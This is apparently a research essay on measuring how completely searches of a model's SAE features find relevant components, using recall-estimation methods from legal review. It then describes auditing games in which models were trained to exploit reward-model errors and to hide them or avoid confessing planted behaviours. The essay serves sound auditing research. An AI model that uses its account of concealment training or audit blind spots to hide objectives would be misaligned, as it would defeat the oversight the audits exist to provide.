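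8. Publish both judges' verdicts, the searches that returned each component and its chance of selection. Mark unjudged components as unjudged, not as irrelevant. A tool's score should state precision with its bounds, recall over the known relevant components, and the share of its results that no one has judged.

9. When a new tool appears, judge its unjudged top 30 for every query before comparing it with the others, and rescore the older tools with the enlarged set. Mix some previously judged components into the new batch to check that the standard hasn't shifted. Buckley and colleagues did the same when they looked for missing documents in an old collection, and rejudged five known ones per query.

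## Estimating recall when the number of relevant components is unknown

Even a good test set measures recall only over the relevant components that somebody has found. The best-known attempt to count what a search missed is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested an IBM search program called STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a company in a lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests, and paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, and each search went on until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

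Blair and Maron used 11 of the requests to check their own methods and scored the other 40. Average precision was 79 per cent, but average recall was only 20 per cent, and just one request had recall above 75 per cent. The lawyers had no way to notice the low recall, because they saw only what the search returned, and most of it was relevant.

### How they looked for the missing documents

For most requests, less than 2 per cent of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled groups of documents where the search seemed likely to have missed relevant ones. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they chose the groups. Suppose a query required four terms. Documents with some of the terms but not all four fall into 14 separate groups (2⁴ − 2), such as those with the first three terms but not the fourth.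 The search had returned none of these documents, but many were on related subjects. Blair and Maron drew random samples from such groups and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that they were judging samples.

They also followed the vocabulary from one document to the next. One request concerned "trap correction", which other documents called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". They searched for these terms for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time. In another request, people who might have been to blame for an accident tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A label search can likewise miss a relevant component if its label uses words that the auditor did not think of.

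The 20 per cent recall figure is a maximum because the samples covered only a small part of the collection. Blair and Maron wrote that they might not have found even half of the relevant documents the search missed, in which case recall was about 11 per cent or less. Blair points out that this kind of study gives testers an incentive not to look hard for misses, since those who make little effort will report high recall. The full test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

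People also stop too early when the search is very good. *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?* (Allan, Carterette and Lewis, 2005) describes an experiment in which searchers had to find every answer to questions such as which US states and territories hold caucuses. The researchers controlled the quality of the ranked results by mixing in correct answers, and told the searchers to continue until they had exhausted the topic. On average, the searchers stopped after finding 38 per cent of the answers with the worst rankings and 56 per cent with nearly perfect ones. An auditor's feeling that a search is complete is therefore poor evidence of recall.

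### What a random sample can rule out

Judging the returned components more carefully does not reveal how many relevant ones the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that judgments of returned items alone cannot set any useful limit on the number of misses. Suppose two dictionaries are identical on every returned feature, but the remaining features are all irrelevant in one and all relevant in the other. A procedure that looks only at the returned features must give the same answer for both.

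The tester therefore has to sample the unreturned components. The share of them that is relevant is called the elusion rate. If a search leaves N components unreturned, and a random sample of n of these contains k relevant ones, then

estimated elusion rate = k / n

estimated misses = N · k / n

If the search returned H relevant components, its estimated recall is

H / (H + N · k / n)

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000,000 features and a search returns 200, of which 40 are relevant. The tester judges a random 3,000 of the remaining 999,800 and finds none relevant. The formula gives zero misses and 100 per cent recall.

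That figure is far too optimistic, as the upper bound on misses shows. If the true elusion rate is e, a sample of n contains no relevant feature with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three. For n = 3,000 the bound is just under 0.001, or about 1,000 missed features. The sample is therefore consistent with recall anywhere from 40/1,040, which is under 4 per cent, to 100 per cent.

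A single relevant feature in the sample would stand for 333 misses and reduce estimated recall from 100 to 11 per cent. The lower bound on recall would fall only from 3.9 to 2.5 per cent, so it is the more stable number to report.

The estimate also tends to be too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search returns 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so true recall is 25 per cent. The tester samples 100 of the 2,000 returned documents and 100 of the 100,000 unreturned ones. Over many repetitions, the average estimate is 31 per cent. In about one repetition in twenty, the unreturned sample contains no relevant documents, so estimated recall is 100 per cent. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

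### Choosing an interval

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly here because it assumes symmetrical errors, and recall estimates from rare items are heavily skewed. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, 95 per cent intervals of this type contained the true recall only 86 per cent of the time. One team at TREC's 2009 legal search task had an estimated recall of 78 per cent, with an interval from 49 to 107 per cent.

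Webber recommends a Bayesian method, which combines the sample with a starting assumption about how common relevant items are. For the same team, it gave an interval of 45 to 93 per cent, and its average coverage was close to 95 per cent in all the simulations. But when a sample contains no relevant items, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Webber's recommended assumption would give an upper bound of about 640 misses in the feature example, instead of 1,000.

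Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use exact bounds, which hold with at least the stated confidence whatever the true number of misses. These bounds can be wider than necessary, but that seems acceptable for a safety audit, because a guarantee that holds only on average may fail when there are many misses.

If the returned list is too long to judge in full, the tester has to sample it too. Webber found that giving about 20 per cent of the judgments to returned items and 80 per cent to unreturned ones kept the recall interval close to its narrowest in most cases examined. This split would make the precision estimate less accurate.

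### The cost of judging rare items

In the example, 80 per cent recall would mean at most 10 misses, since 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80. The tester therefore has to rule out 11 or more. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the sample size needed to rule out m or more misses with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the sample turns out to contain no relevant item:

n = N · (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

With N = 999,800 and m = 11, this requires about 240,000 judgments. At two minutes each, they would take one person about four years of full-time work.

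The cost depends on the size of the dictionary and on how common the concept is:

| Relevant features returned | Misses allowed for 80% recall | Judgments, 1,000,000 features | Judgments, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 776,000 | 50,300 |
| 40 | 10 | 238,000 | 15,400 |
| 400 | 100 | 29,200 | 1,900 |

Estimating recall is practical for a broad concept in a small dictionary, but not for a narrow concept in a large one. A hidden objective is likely to be narrow.

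These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the sample contains no relevant features. Suppose the search missed five features, for a recall of 89 per cent. A sample of 240,000 would contain at least one of the five about three times out of four, and the test would then fail even though the search had met its target. A test that such a search would usually pass needs even more judgments.

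Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that a cleverer procedure can't greatly reduce the number of judgments without assumptions about where the misses are. They compare a dictionary with no misses to one in which 11 relevant features are hidden at random. Until the tester judges one of the 11, both dictionaries produce the same judgments. A tester who has judged 1 per cent of the unreturned features has had at most an 11 per cent chance of finding any of them. A procedure that wrongly passes a bad search at most 5 per cent of the time, and wrongly fails a perfect one at most 5 per cent of the time, must judge at least 0.9 · N/m features on average. Here that is about 82,000, a third as many as the simple test requires, and the limit holds even if each judgment guides the choice of the next.

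Rules of thumb from legal search can mislead at such low rates. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For a million features, that margin is 20,000 features. Yang and colleagues also calculate that estimating recall to within five points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which means sampling about 38,500 documents if 1 per cent are relevant. No sample can contain that many relevant features if a concept has only 50 in the whole dictionary.

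### When the judge makes mistakes

We have assumed so far that every judgment is correct. Now suppose the judge wrongly calls 1 per cent of irrelevant features relevant. The sample of 3,000 will then contain about 30 false positives, even if the search missed nothing. Scaling up to the whole dictionary turns these into about 10,000 falsely counted misses, and estimated recall falls to 0.4 per cent.

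The tester might try to subtract the errors. If the judge recognises a share s of relevant features and wrongly accepts a share f of irrelevant ones, then

observed rate = s · e + f · (1 − e)

and one can solve for e. This works when relevant items are common, but here the errors outnumber them. With s = 0.9, f = 0.01 and no misses, the sample should contain 30 apparent positives. With 1,000 real misses it should contain about 33. The count varies by about 11 in either direction from one sample to the next, so it can't separate the two cases, even if the tester knows f exactly.

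Rechecking every apparent positive works better and takes little time, because there are only about 30. Someone could spend 20 minutes on each, using steering results and new test texts, and finish in 10 hours. The recheck has to be strict, because each false positive left in adds another 333 misses that don't exist to the estimate.

Rechecking positives doesn't find relevant features that the judge overlooked. If the judge recognises only half of the relevant features, the upper bound on misses for a clean sample doubles from about 1,000 to about 2,000. The judging protocol can measure this error if its controls include known relevant features. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume perfect judgments for their main guarantees, but they extend one to judges who recognise at least a known share of the relevant items.

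The lawyers in the STAIRS study were unusually reliable. When Blair and Maron sent them some of the same documents again, they never switched a verdict between relevant and irrelevant, although they sometimes changed the degree of relevance. But they were judging documents for their own case. Judges of components have no comparable advantage, and they may also expect any component the search didn't return to be irrelevant. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) recommends embedding blind judgments in the ordinary review, so that judges can't tell which items will be used to estimate recall.

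Using a language model as the judge makes large samples practical, but it makes these errors more important. A model could judge all 999,800 unreturned features. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would flag about 10,000, which people could check in about 330 hours. This could find many misses, but the model would then be another search method, and any relevant features it overlooked would be among the roughly 990,000 it did not flag. Ruling out 11 or more misses there would take nearly as many reliable judgments as before.

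### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Most search tools rank the whole dictionary, so misses are probably more common just below the cut-off than near the bottom. The stratified sampling described for test sets can exploit this if the tester judges a larger share of the bands just below the cut-off. With each relevant component weighted by one over its chance of selection, the estimate is

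misses = Σ N_b · k_b / n_b, summed over the bands b

where band b has N_b components, and the n_b that the tester judges include k_b relevant ones. The same 3,000 judgments could be spent like this:

| Band | Features | Judged | Relevant | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 201 to 2,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Ranks 2,001 to 20,000 | 18,000 | 900 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
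| All lower ranks | 980,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 653 | 0 |

The search missed an estimated 38 relevant features, which gives a recall of 40/78, or 51 per cent. This estimate is more useful than the result from the simple sample of 3,000, which contained no missed features. The tester also now has seven relevant features that the search missed.

But the bottom band is still largely unknown. Finding one relevant feature in its sample would have raised the estimate from 38 misses to 691 and lowered recall to 5 per cent. The upper bound for that band alone is about 1,950 misses, almost twice the bound for the whole dictionary under simple sampling, because the band received only half of the judgments. Stratification gives a better estimate than simple sampling if the ranking is informative, but a weaker guarantee if it isn't.

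The usual formula for the uncertainty hides this problem:

variance = Σ N_b² · (1 − n_b/N_b) · p_b(1 − p_b) / (n_b − 1), where p_b = k_b / n_b

When a band's sample contains no relevant component, p_b is zero and the band adds nothing to the variance. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of about 20 misses and a 95 per cent upper limit of about 78. Both figures treat the 980,000 lowest-ranked features as if they were all known to be irrelevant. A tester should calculate an exact bound for any band with no hits and report it separately.

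*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, used this kind of estimate to check how many papers it had wrongly excluded. A second reader reread 122 of 591 excluded records, across 41 categories of exclusion. The weighted estimate was that 4.5 per cent of exclusions were mistakes, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.4 per cent. That implied about 21 more eligible papers among the records that were not reread, and a recall of 98.6 per cent. The interval is probably too narrow, because only about three records were reread in each category and many categories may have added nothing to the estimated variance.

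The review could use such a small sample because mistakes were fairly common among the excluded records. It also notes that the 98.6 per cent covers only papers its searches returned. The same limit applies to a component test that samples only from a pool, because a bias in the pool carries over to the estimate.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture avoids random sampling of the dictionary altogether. Ecologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a label search finds 40 relevant features, an activation search finds 30, and 20 features are in both sets. The activation search found 20 of the label search's 40, so its recall seems to be 50 per cent. If its 30 features are half of the total, the total is 60. In general,

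estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the two searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different features, so their estimated recall was 50/60, or 83 per cent. This estimate required judging only the features they returned.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the activation search is no more likely to find a feature the label search found than one it missed. Search methods often break this assumption. A common, clearly defined feature with strong activations is likely to have a good label and to rank high in an activation search, while both searches may miss a rare or absorbed feature.

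Suppose the dictionary has 100 relevant features. Two independent searches that found 40 and 30 of them would share 12 on average, and 40 × 30 / 12 gives the correct total of 100. If both searches tend to find the same easy features, they may share 20, and the estimated total falls to 60. Together the searches would then have found 50 features, so their estimated recall would be 83 per cent when their true recall is 50 per cent.

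A confidence interval doesn't reveal this error. The standard formula for two catches gives a standard error of about five features and an interval of roughly 50 to 70 for the total, well below the true total of 100. The interval accounts for random variation under independence, but not for features that both methods tend to miss.

The estimated total can also be too high. A search by label and a search by effect on the output may find mostly different features. If they shared only 6, the estimated total would be 200, even if the true total were 100. Very different methods can therefore find more of the relevant features, but they don't necessarily satisfy the independence assumption any better than similar methods do.

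With more than two searches, a tester can use Chao's estimator, which compares the number of features that exactly one search found (f₁) with the number that exactly two found (f₂). With t searches,

unseen features ≈ ((t − 1)/t) · f₁² / (2f₂)

If six searches found 30 features once and 15 twice, Chao's estimator suggests that all six missed another 25. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) cites work by Bron and colleagues that uses this estimator to decide when to stop a document review. The estimator allows some items to be harder to find than others. It is meant to give a lower limit on the total, so recall calculated from it is more likely to be too high than too low. It can't count features that none of the searches could ever find.

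For components, capture-recapture is most useful as a warning that the searches have missed many features. A low recall estimate is good reason to keep looking, but a high one may only mean that the searches missed the same features.

### Hiding known relevant features

A tester can guarantee independence by making one of the two searches a random sample. The tester judges features drawn at random from the whole dictionary until enough relevant ones turn up, hides those from the searcher, and checks what share of them the search finds. That share is an unbiased estimate of recall.

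Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), turned this into a rule for document review called the target method. The tester collects ten random relevant documents, and the review, which is given no information about which ones they are, continues until it has found all ten. If it stopped before reaching 70 per cent recall, all ten would have to be among the first 70 per cent of relevant documents found, which has a probability of at most 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. The method therefore reaches 70 per cent recall with at least 95 per cent confidence.

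Collecting the ten relevant items takes the most work. It requires about 1,000 judgments if 1 per cent of documents are relevant, but about 200,000 if 50 features in a million are relevant. The work of judging rare items has therefore only moved to a different step.

An easier version checks whether the search finds features that the tester already knows to be relevant, perhaps from an earlier audit or from matching against annotated texts. Something is clearly wrong with the search if it misses most of them, but recall may be low even if it finds them all. An earlier method already found these features, so they may be easier to find than the other relevant ones.

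Bad labels could make this difference large. Suppose a search finds 95 per cent of relevant features with good labels and 20 per cent of those with bad ones, and that 38 per cent of labels are bad, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's hand check. True recall is then 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 67 per cent, but a check that plants only features with good labels gives 95 per cent. The tester should therefore also plant difficult cases, such as features with vague labels or features known mainly from their effects, and report the result for each type separately.

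Even if the planted features were a random sample, ten would be too few to estimate recall precisely. Finding eight of the ten gives an estimate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 49 per cent. Finding all ten raises that bound to 74 per cent.

A recall score measured on planted features should also have a label that distinguishes it from recall over all relevant components. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared two human workflows and seven language-model runs on how many of 316 verified eligible records they kept. It calls this measure "operational recall" because nobody had verified eligibility for the rest of the collection.

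### When to stop searching

In practice, an auditor usually searches, judges a sample of the remaining features, searches again if the sample contains a relevant one, and stops when a sample contains none. Document reviewers call this "accept on zero". Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that it gives false confidence because each repetition is another chance for a bad search to pass by luck.

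Suppose 1,000 relevant features remain and the extra searches find almost none of them. Each sample of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance of containing no relevant feature. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one sample contains none is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. The auditor would stop after such a sample and report 95 per cent confidence in a bound that is no longer valid.

To fix this, the auditor can run a single final test, on features that played no part in improving the search, and accept the result. Alternatively, the auditor can set the number of rounds in advance and divide the 5 per cent risk among them. With five rounds at 1 per cent each, ruling out 1,000 misses takes about 4,600 new judgments per round instead of 3,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist on new judgments because the old ones have already influenced the search. If the auditor adds a query after seeing a missed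 feature in the sample, the improved search will find that feature, but this is little evidence about misses outside the sample.

Lewis and colleagues also developed a rule that stays valid while a review is in progress. It extends the target method to any recall target and allows the review to miss a few hidden items. The auditor collects r random relevant items before the review and stops when the review has found j of them. The value of j is the smallest number for which stopping below the target recall has a probability of at most 5 per cent. For 80 per cent recall and r = 14, the review must find all 14, since 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044. With larger samples it can miss some:

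| Hidden relevant items | Must be found | Judgments to collect them, 50 relevant in 1,000,000 | Judgments to collect them, 5,000 relevant in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | about 275,000 | about 2,800 |
| 30 | 28 | about 590,000 | about 6,000 |
| 50 | 45 | about 980,000 | about 10,000 |
| 158 | 135 | impossible | about 31,600 |

Checking progress after every item does no harm here, because j is fixed in advance and a lucky estimate can't end the review early. The rule also works with any method of choosing what to review next, so an auditor could switch between label searches, activation searches and browsing.

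A larger hidden sample can reduce the total work. With only 14 hidden items, one that is very hard to find can keep the review going long after it has reached 80 per cent recall. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests on news articles, the most laborious of 100 runs took 14 times as much work with 14 hidden items as with 30. For rare features, though, collecting even 14 takes more work than the simple elusion test.

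Stopping rules that take less work offer no guarantee of recall. Yang and colleagues survey several that stop when recent batches contain few relevant documents, or when the curve of relevant documents found flattens. For components, either sign may show only that one search method has found all it can. A label search, for example, will stop producing relevant features once it has used up the matching labels, even if many relevant features have other labels.

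Yang and colleagues propose estimating recall from the ranking model. The model gives every item a probability of being relevant, and the sum of these probabilities over the unreviewed items estimates how many relevant ones remain. This worked well in their document tests, but it requires accurate probabilities. In a dictionary of a million features, probabilities that are too high by an average of just 0.001 would inflate the estimated number of missed features by about 1,000.

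*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a rule for when to stop searching. Training such a rule for components would require past searches with known answers, and nobody has yet published a suitable collection.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, question whether recall is the right target. They studied reviews of medical tests, where the reader wants to know whether a test's accuracy exceeds a threshold. Their best rule stops when the 95 per cent interval around the accuracy estimate no longer includes the threshold. They tried it on 135 questions, once for sensitivity (the share of sick people that the test detects) and once for the false-positive rate. The table compares it with a rule that stops when the curve of relevant studies flattens.

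| | New rule, sensitivity | Flattening rule, sensitivity | New rule, false positives | Flattening rule, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall when it stopped | 42% | 91% | 31% | 91% |
| Same conclusion as all the evidence | 92.6% | 98.1% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Documents left unread | 74% | 75% | 85% | 75% |

The new rule usually led to the right conclusion with fewer than half of the relevant studies. For sensitivity, however, it saved no more reading than the older rule and was wrong more often. Its clearest advantage was that it did not stop the search when the evidence could not settle the question.

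This approach suits some questions about components, such as whether a set of features covers at least 75 per cent of deceptive passages. An auditor can stop when the estimate is clearly above or below that figure. The approach does not suit a search for a hidden objective, because one missed feature could reverse the conclusion, and the features found so far provide little information about it.

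*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) bases the choice of when to stop on the decision that the search is meant to inform. It criticises rules that certify recall for ignoring how much screening the certificate requires, and chooses the stopping point with the best expected result, given the effort of further screening and the consequences of a wrong decision. An auditor using such a rule would have to quantify the harm of missing a dangerous component and estimate the probability that one remains. That probability is hard to estimate for rare components, since 3,000 judgments that turn up no relevant component are compatible with the search having missed none or 1,000.

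## Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor who searches a model's components usually wants to answer a question about the model itself, such as whether it has a hidden objective. Researchers can test this kind of audit directly by training a behaviour into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and checking whether they find it. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, nobody has to judge thousands of components. The auditors also have to think of their own queries, whereas the tests described so far supplied them.

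### Planting an objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It concerned reward models, which learn to imitate human ratings and then score a chatbot's answers during its training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would dislike it. The training had four parts:

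1. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. A language model then wrote articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented these mistakes as the findings of an Oxford study.
2. They trained Claude on these documents, so that it learned about the mistakes as if they were facts.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 mistakes in its answers.
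4. They trained it not to reveal any of this when questioned.

Researchers can choose which behaviours to reward, but they can't be sure what objective the model learns from them. Marks and colleagues therefore tested whether their model had learned the objective they intended. The model exploited the five mistakes that they had left out of the third step, as well as new ones that it read about in a news article in the prompt. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not have exploited either set.

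### Four teams

Four teams then audited the model. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. One of the samples had 4.5 million sequences of text, of which about 450 (1 in 10,000) came from the invented documents. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the mistakes of reward models and list more than 90 per cent of these mistakes. The table gives the time teams took to discover that the model knew about the mistakes, since the rest was easy after that.

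| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Clock hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, data, SAEs | looked at the features active on one sentence | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | model, data, SAEs | combined features with prompting attacks | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | model, data, no SAEs | used prompting attacks, then searched the data for keywords | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | messages only | did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

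Team 2 first noticed a feature that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend films at the end of an answer. The team looked at other features with similar directions, a search that needs neither a label nor a query. Through one of these features, the team found odd training transcripts and used them to think of prompts that made the model show more of its habits. Finally, the team listed the habits in a single prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about the mistakes of reward models.

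The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. One member in New York found the documents after 1.5 hours, before most colleagues in California were awake, so the organisers made that person a separate team, Team 1. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group, which makes it weak evidence that SAEs made the audit much faster. The rest of that group, Team 2, needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs.

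The evidence that access to training data helped is clearer. All three teams with access succeeded, while Team 4, which had none, identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. But Team 4 was also the only team made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, so access was not the only difference.

### Where the decisive feature ranked

The auditor on Team 1 ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." and read through the features most active on the final full stop. The auditor went through almost 200 features before reaching the one that revealed the model's objective. An auditor who stopped at 100 would have missed it, even though the dictionary contained the feature and the query was good. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature would have appeared much sooner if the auditor had chosen the word "behaviors" instead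 of the full stop.

After the game, the researchers trained a new SAE with a million features and tracked one feature about reward models' mistakes across four prompts. They ranked features both by activation on a single chosen token and by total activation over the whole text.

| Prompt | Rank at the chosen token | Rank over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours | 6 | 37 |
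| A sentence saying that the assistant has some weird behaviours | 7 | 11 |
| A conversation in which the model needlessly gives the atomic number of gold | inactive | 18 |
| A conversation in which the model adds a verse about the poem it has just written | inactive | 51 |

The first two prompts describe the problem in words, and for these the search worked better at a single token than over the whole text. The other two only demonstrate the behaviour. In both, the feature was inactive at the chosen token, so an auditor could not have found it in that token's list. Over the whole text it ranked 18th and 51st out of a million, high enough for a patient auditor to find.

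An auditor who reads the top 20 features finds the feature on two of the four prompts with either the single-token or the whole-text ranking, and on three with both. The single-token ranking has the higher average reciprocal rank (0.08 against 0.05), even though it misses the feature completely on half of the prompts. The whole-text ranking is better for an auditor willing to read 50 or 60 features.

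Marks and colleagues also ranked features by their effect on the output. For a prompt P, an answer C and a feature f, they define the steering effect as

SE(f) = log p(C | P, with f multiplied by 1 + α) − log p(C | P, with f multiplied by 1 − α)

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer. With α = 1, this compares doubling the feature with switching it off. With α = 4, it compares five times the feature's activation with minus three times. A feature that is silent on the whole prompt has an effect of zero, because multiplying zero changes nothing. The next table gives the rank of the best-placed feature about reward models' mistakes, which is not always the same feature. The effects are for α = 4 and ignore the sign.

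| What the model does in the example | Rank by activation over the whole text | Rank by size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the atomic number of gold | 18 | 63 |
| Puts chocolate in an omelette | 18 | 5 |
| Uses exclamation marks in Portuguese | 40 | 16 |
| Adds a verse about the poem | 51 | 8 |
| Uses colour words in Spanish | 62 | 30 |
| Compliments the user in Chinese | 27 | 3 |

Ranking by effect did better in five of the six examples, but the researchers chose its settings after seeing the results. With α = 1, no relevant feature reached the top 100 in three of the examples. The same happened with α = 4 when they kept the sign of the effect, because some of these features had strongly negative effects that nobody could explain. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no way to pick the right settings. The method also needs an example of the behaviour, which an auditor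 may not have.

A third method doesn't require the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour beforehand. Marks and colleagues ran 100 ordinary questions through the model and listed the features that fired on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Two of the 83 features listed were about the mistakes of reward models, a precision of only 2.4 per cent, but an auditor can read 83 features in an afternoon. The researchers thought of this method only after noticing one of the two features firing on those markers, so it still needs a test on a model whose objective the auditor doesn't know.

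### Searching the training data instead

Team 1's success may not show that SAEs can uncover knowledge that a model hides, although Marks and colleagues first interpreted it that way. They later tried a simpler method, embedding the training documents with a small embedding model and searching them with Team 1's sentence as the query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search never runs the audited model, so it can't be revealing anything the model hides. The feature may have responded to the sentence only because both were about the behaviour of AI systems.

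Other text queries worked too, as long as they described the problem:

| Query | Rank of the first revealing document |
|---|---|
| A list of odd behaviours (Team 2's prompt) | 1 |
| "Always writing numbers with decimal places" | 1 |
| "AI model" | 6 |
| Team 1's sentence | 20 |
| "Recommending popular movies" | 32 |
| Queries that mention the extra verse in poems | not found |
| Conversations that demonstrate a behaviour | usually not found |

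Keyword search was less reliable. Half of the documents containing "AI model" were revealing, but fewer than 1 in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend" were.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for SAEs in this study. A conversation about a chocolate omelette shares almost no words with an article about reward models, so a text search has little to match. The SAE search still ranked a relevant feature 18th, apparently because the model had learned a connection between the two that the feature captured. However, the researchers knew the answer when they chose these prompts, and they published only a few. They conclude that SAEs can in principle help with audits, but that more blind tests are needed to show that they do in practice.

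Several details of the set-up also made the planted behaviour easier to find with the SAE. The SAE's training data contained the invented documents, and so did the texts that people read to interpret its features. Someone who opened the right feature saw documents that stated the answer. A subject that comes up in one text out of 10,000 is also common for a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues were concerned about concepts that occur once in a billion tokens. A real hidden objective might not be written down anywhere in the training data, and then the dictionary might have no feature for it.

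The published ranks of 18 and 51 also come from a better SAE than the teams had during the audit. The teams' SAEs had been trained partly on chat data, which made up only 3.4 per cent of the mixture. The researchers were surprised to find that leaving it out gave clearer features for the mistakes of reward models.

### Agents in place of people

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its SAE features. It solved the game in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions. Interpretability tools and text search were both key to its successes.

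The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used an outer loop to combine their findings. This raised the success rate from 13 to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, at least one would succeed 43 per cent of the time with four runs (1 − 0.87⁴) and 75 per cent of the time with ten, so many parallel runs might be expected to do better than 42 per cent. Perhaps the agents kept making the same mistakes, or the outer loop didn't always select the correct answer when an agent had found it.

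Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, which may have raised its score. The agent also sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps one may not help the other.

A second agent had hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This is a kind of recall, but over behaviours instead of components. With only ten behaviours, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 to 93 per cent. The agent also flagged many conversations that a person then had to read.

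### Fifty-six models

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, are visible in almost every answer. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

The 56 models include four for each of 14 behaviours, one for every combination of two ways to plant the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess it. Each behaviour was planted with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 documents that describe it. The models were then trained not to confess. One method gave the model corrected versions of its confessions to imitate, and the other also penalised the original confessions.

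The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the default configuration it could only chat with the audited model, and in each of the other 12 it had one additional tool. After each investigation the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
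| Chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| One of three special prompting methods, used by the agent itself | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by a second model | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| List of active SAE features | little benefit over the default |

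How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the agent found 51.3 per cent of the behaviours planted with documents and protected by the milder training against confessions, but 22.2 per cent of those planted with conversations and protected by the stricter training. On that harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change a model's activations helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. The model in the four-team game had also learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds of model to audit.

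Haiku 4.5 is a small model, much weaker than the strongest ones available now, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the differences between tools to shrink as agents improve. The average of 35.5 per cent also depends on the choice of the 14 behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a tendency to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17. More runs would make the figures for each behaviour more precise, but they wouldn't show how well the agent finds behaviours outside this set.

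### An SAE tool without a query

It would be easy to read the weak SAE result as a failure of concept search, but the agent couldn't search. The SAE tool takes no input and returns the same kind of list every time. It works like this:

1. Run the model on 50 fixed prompts that suit any investigation.
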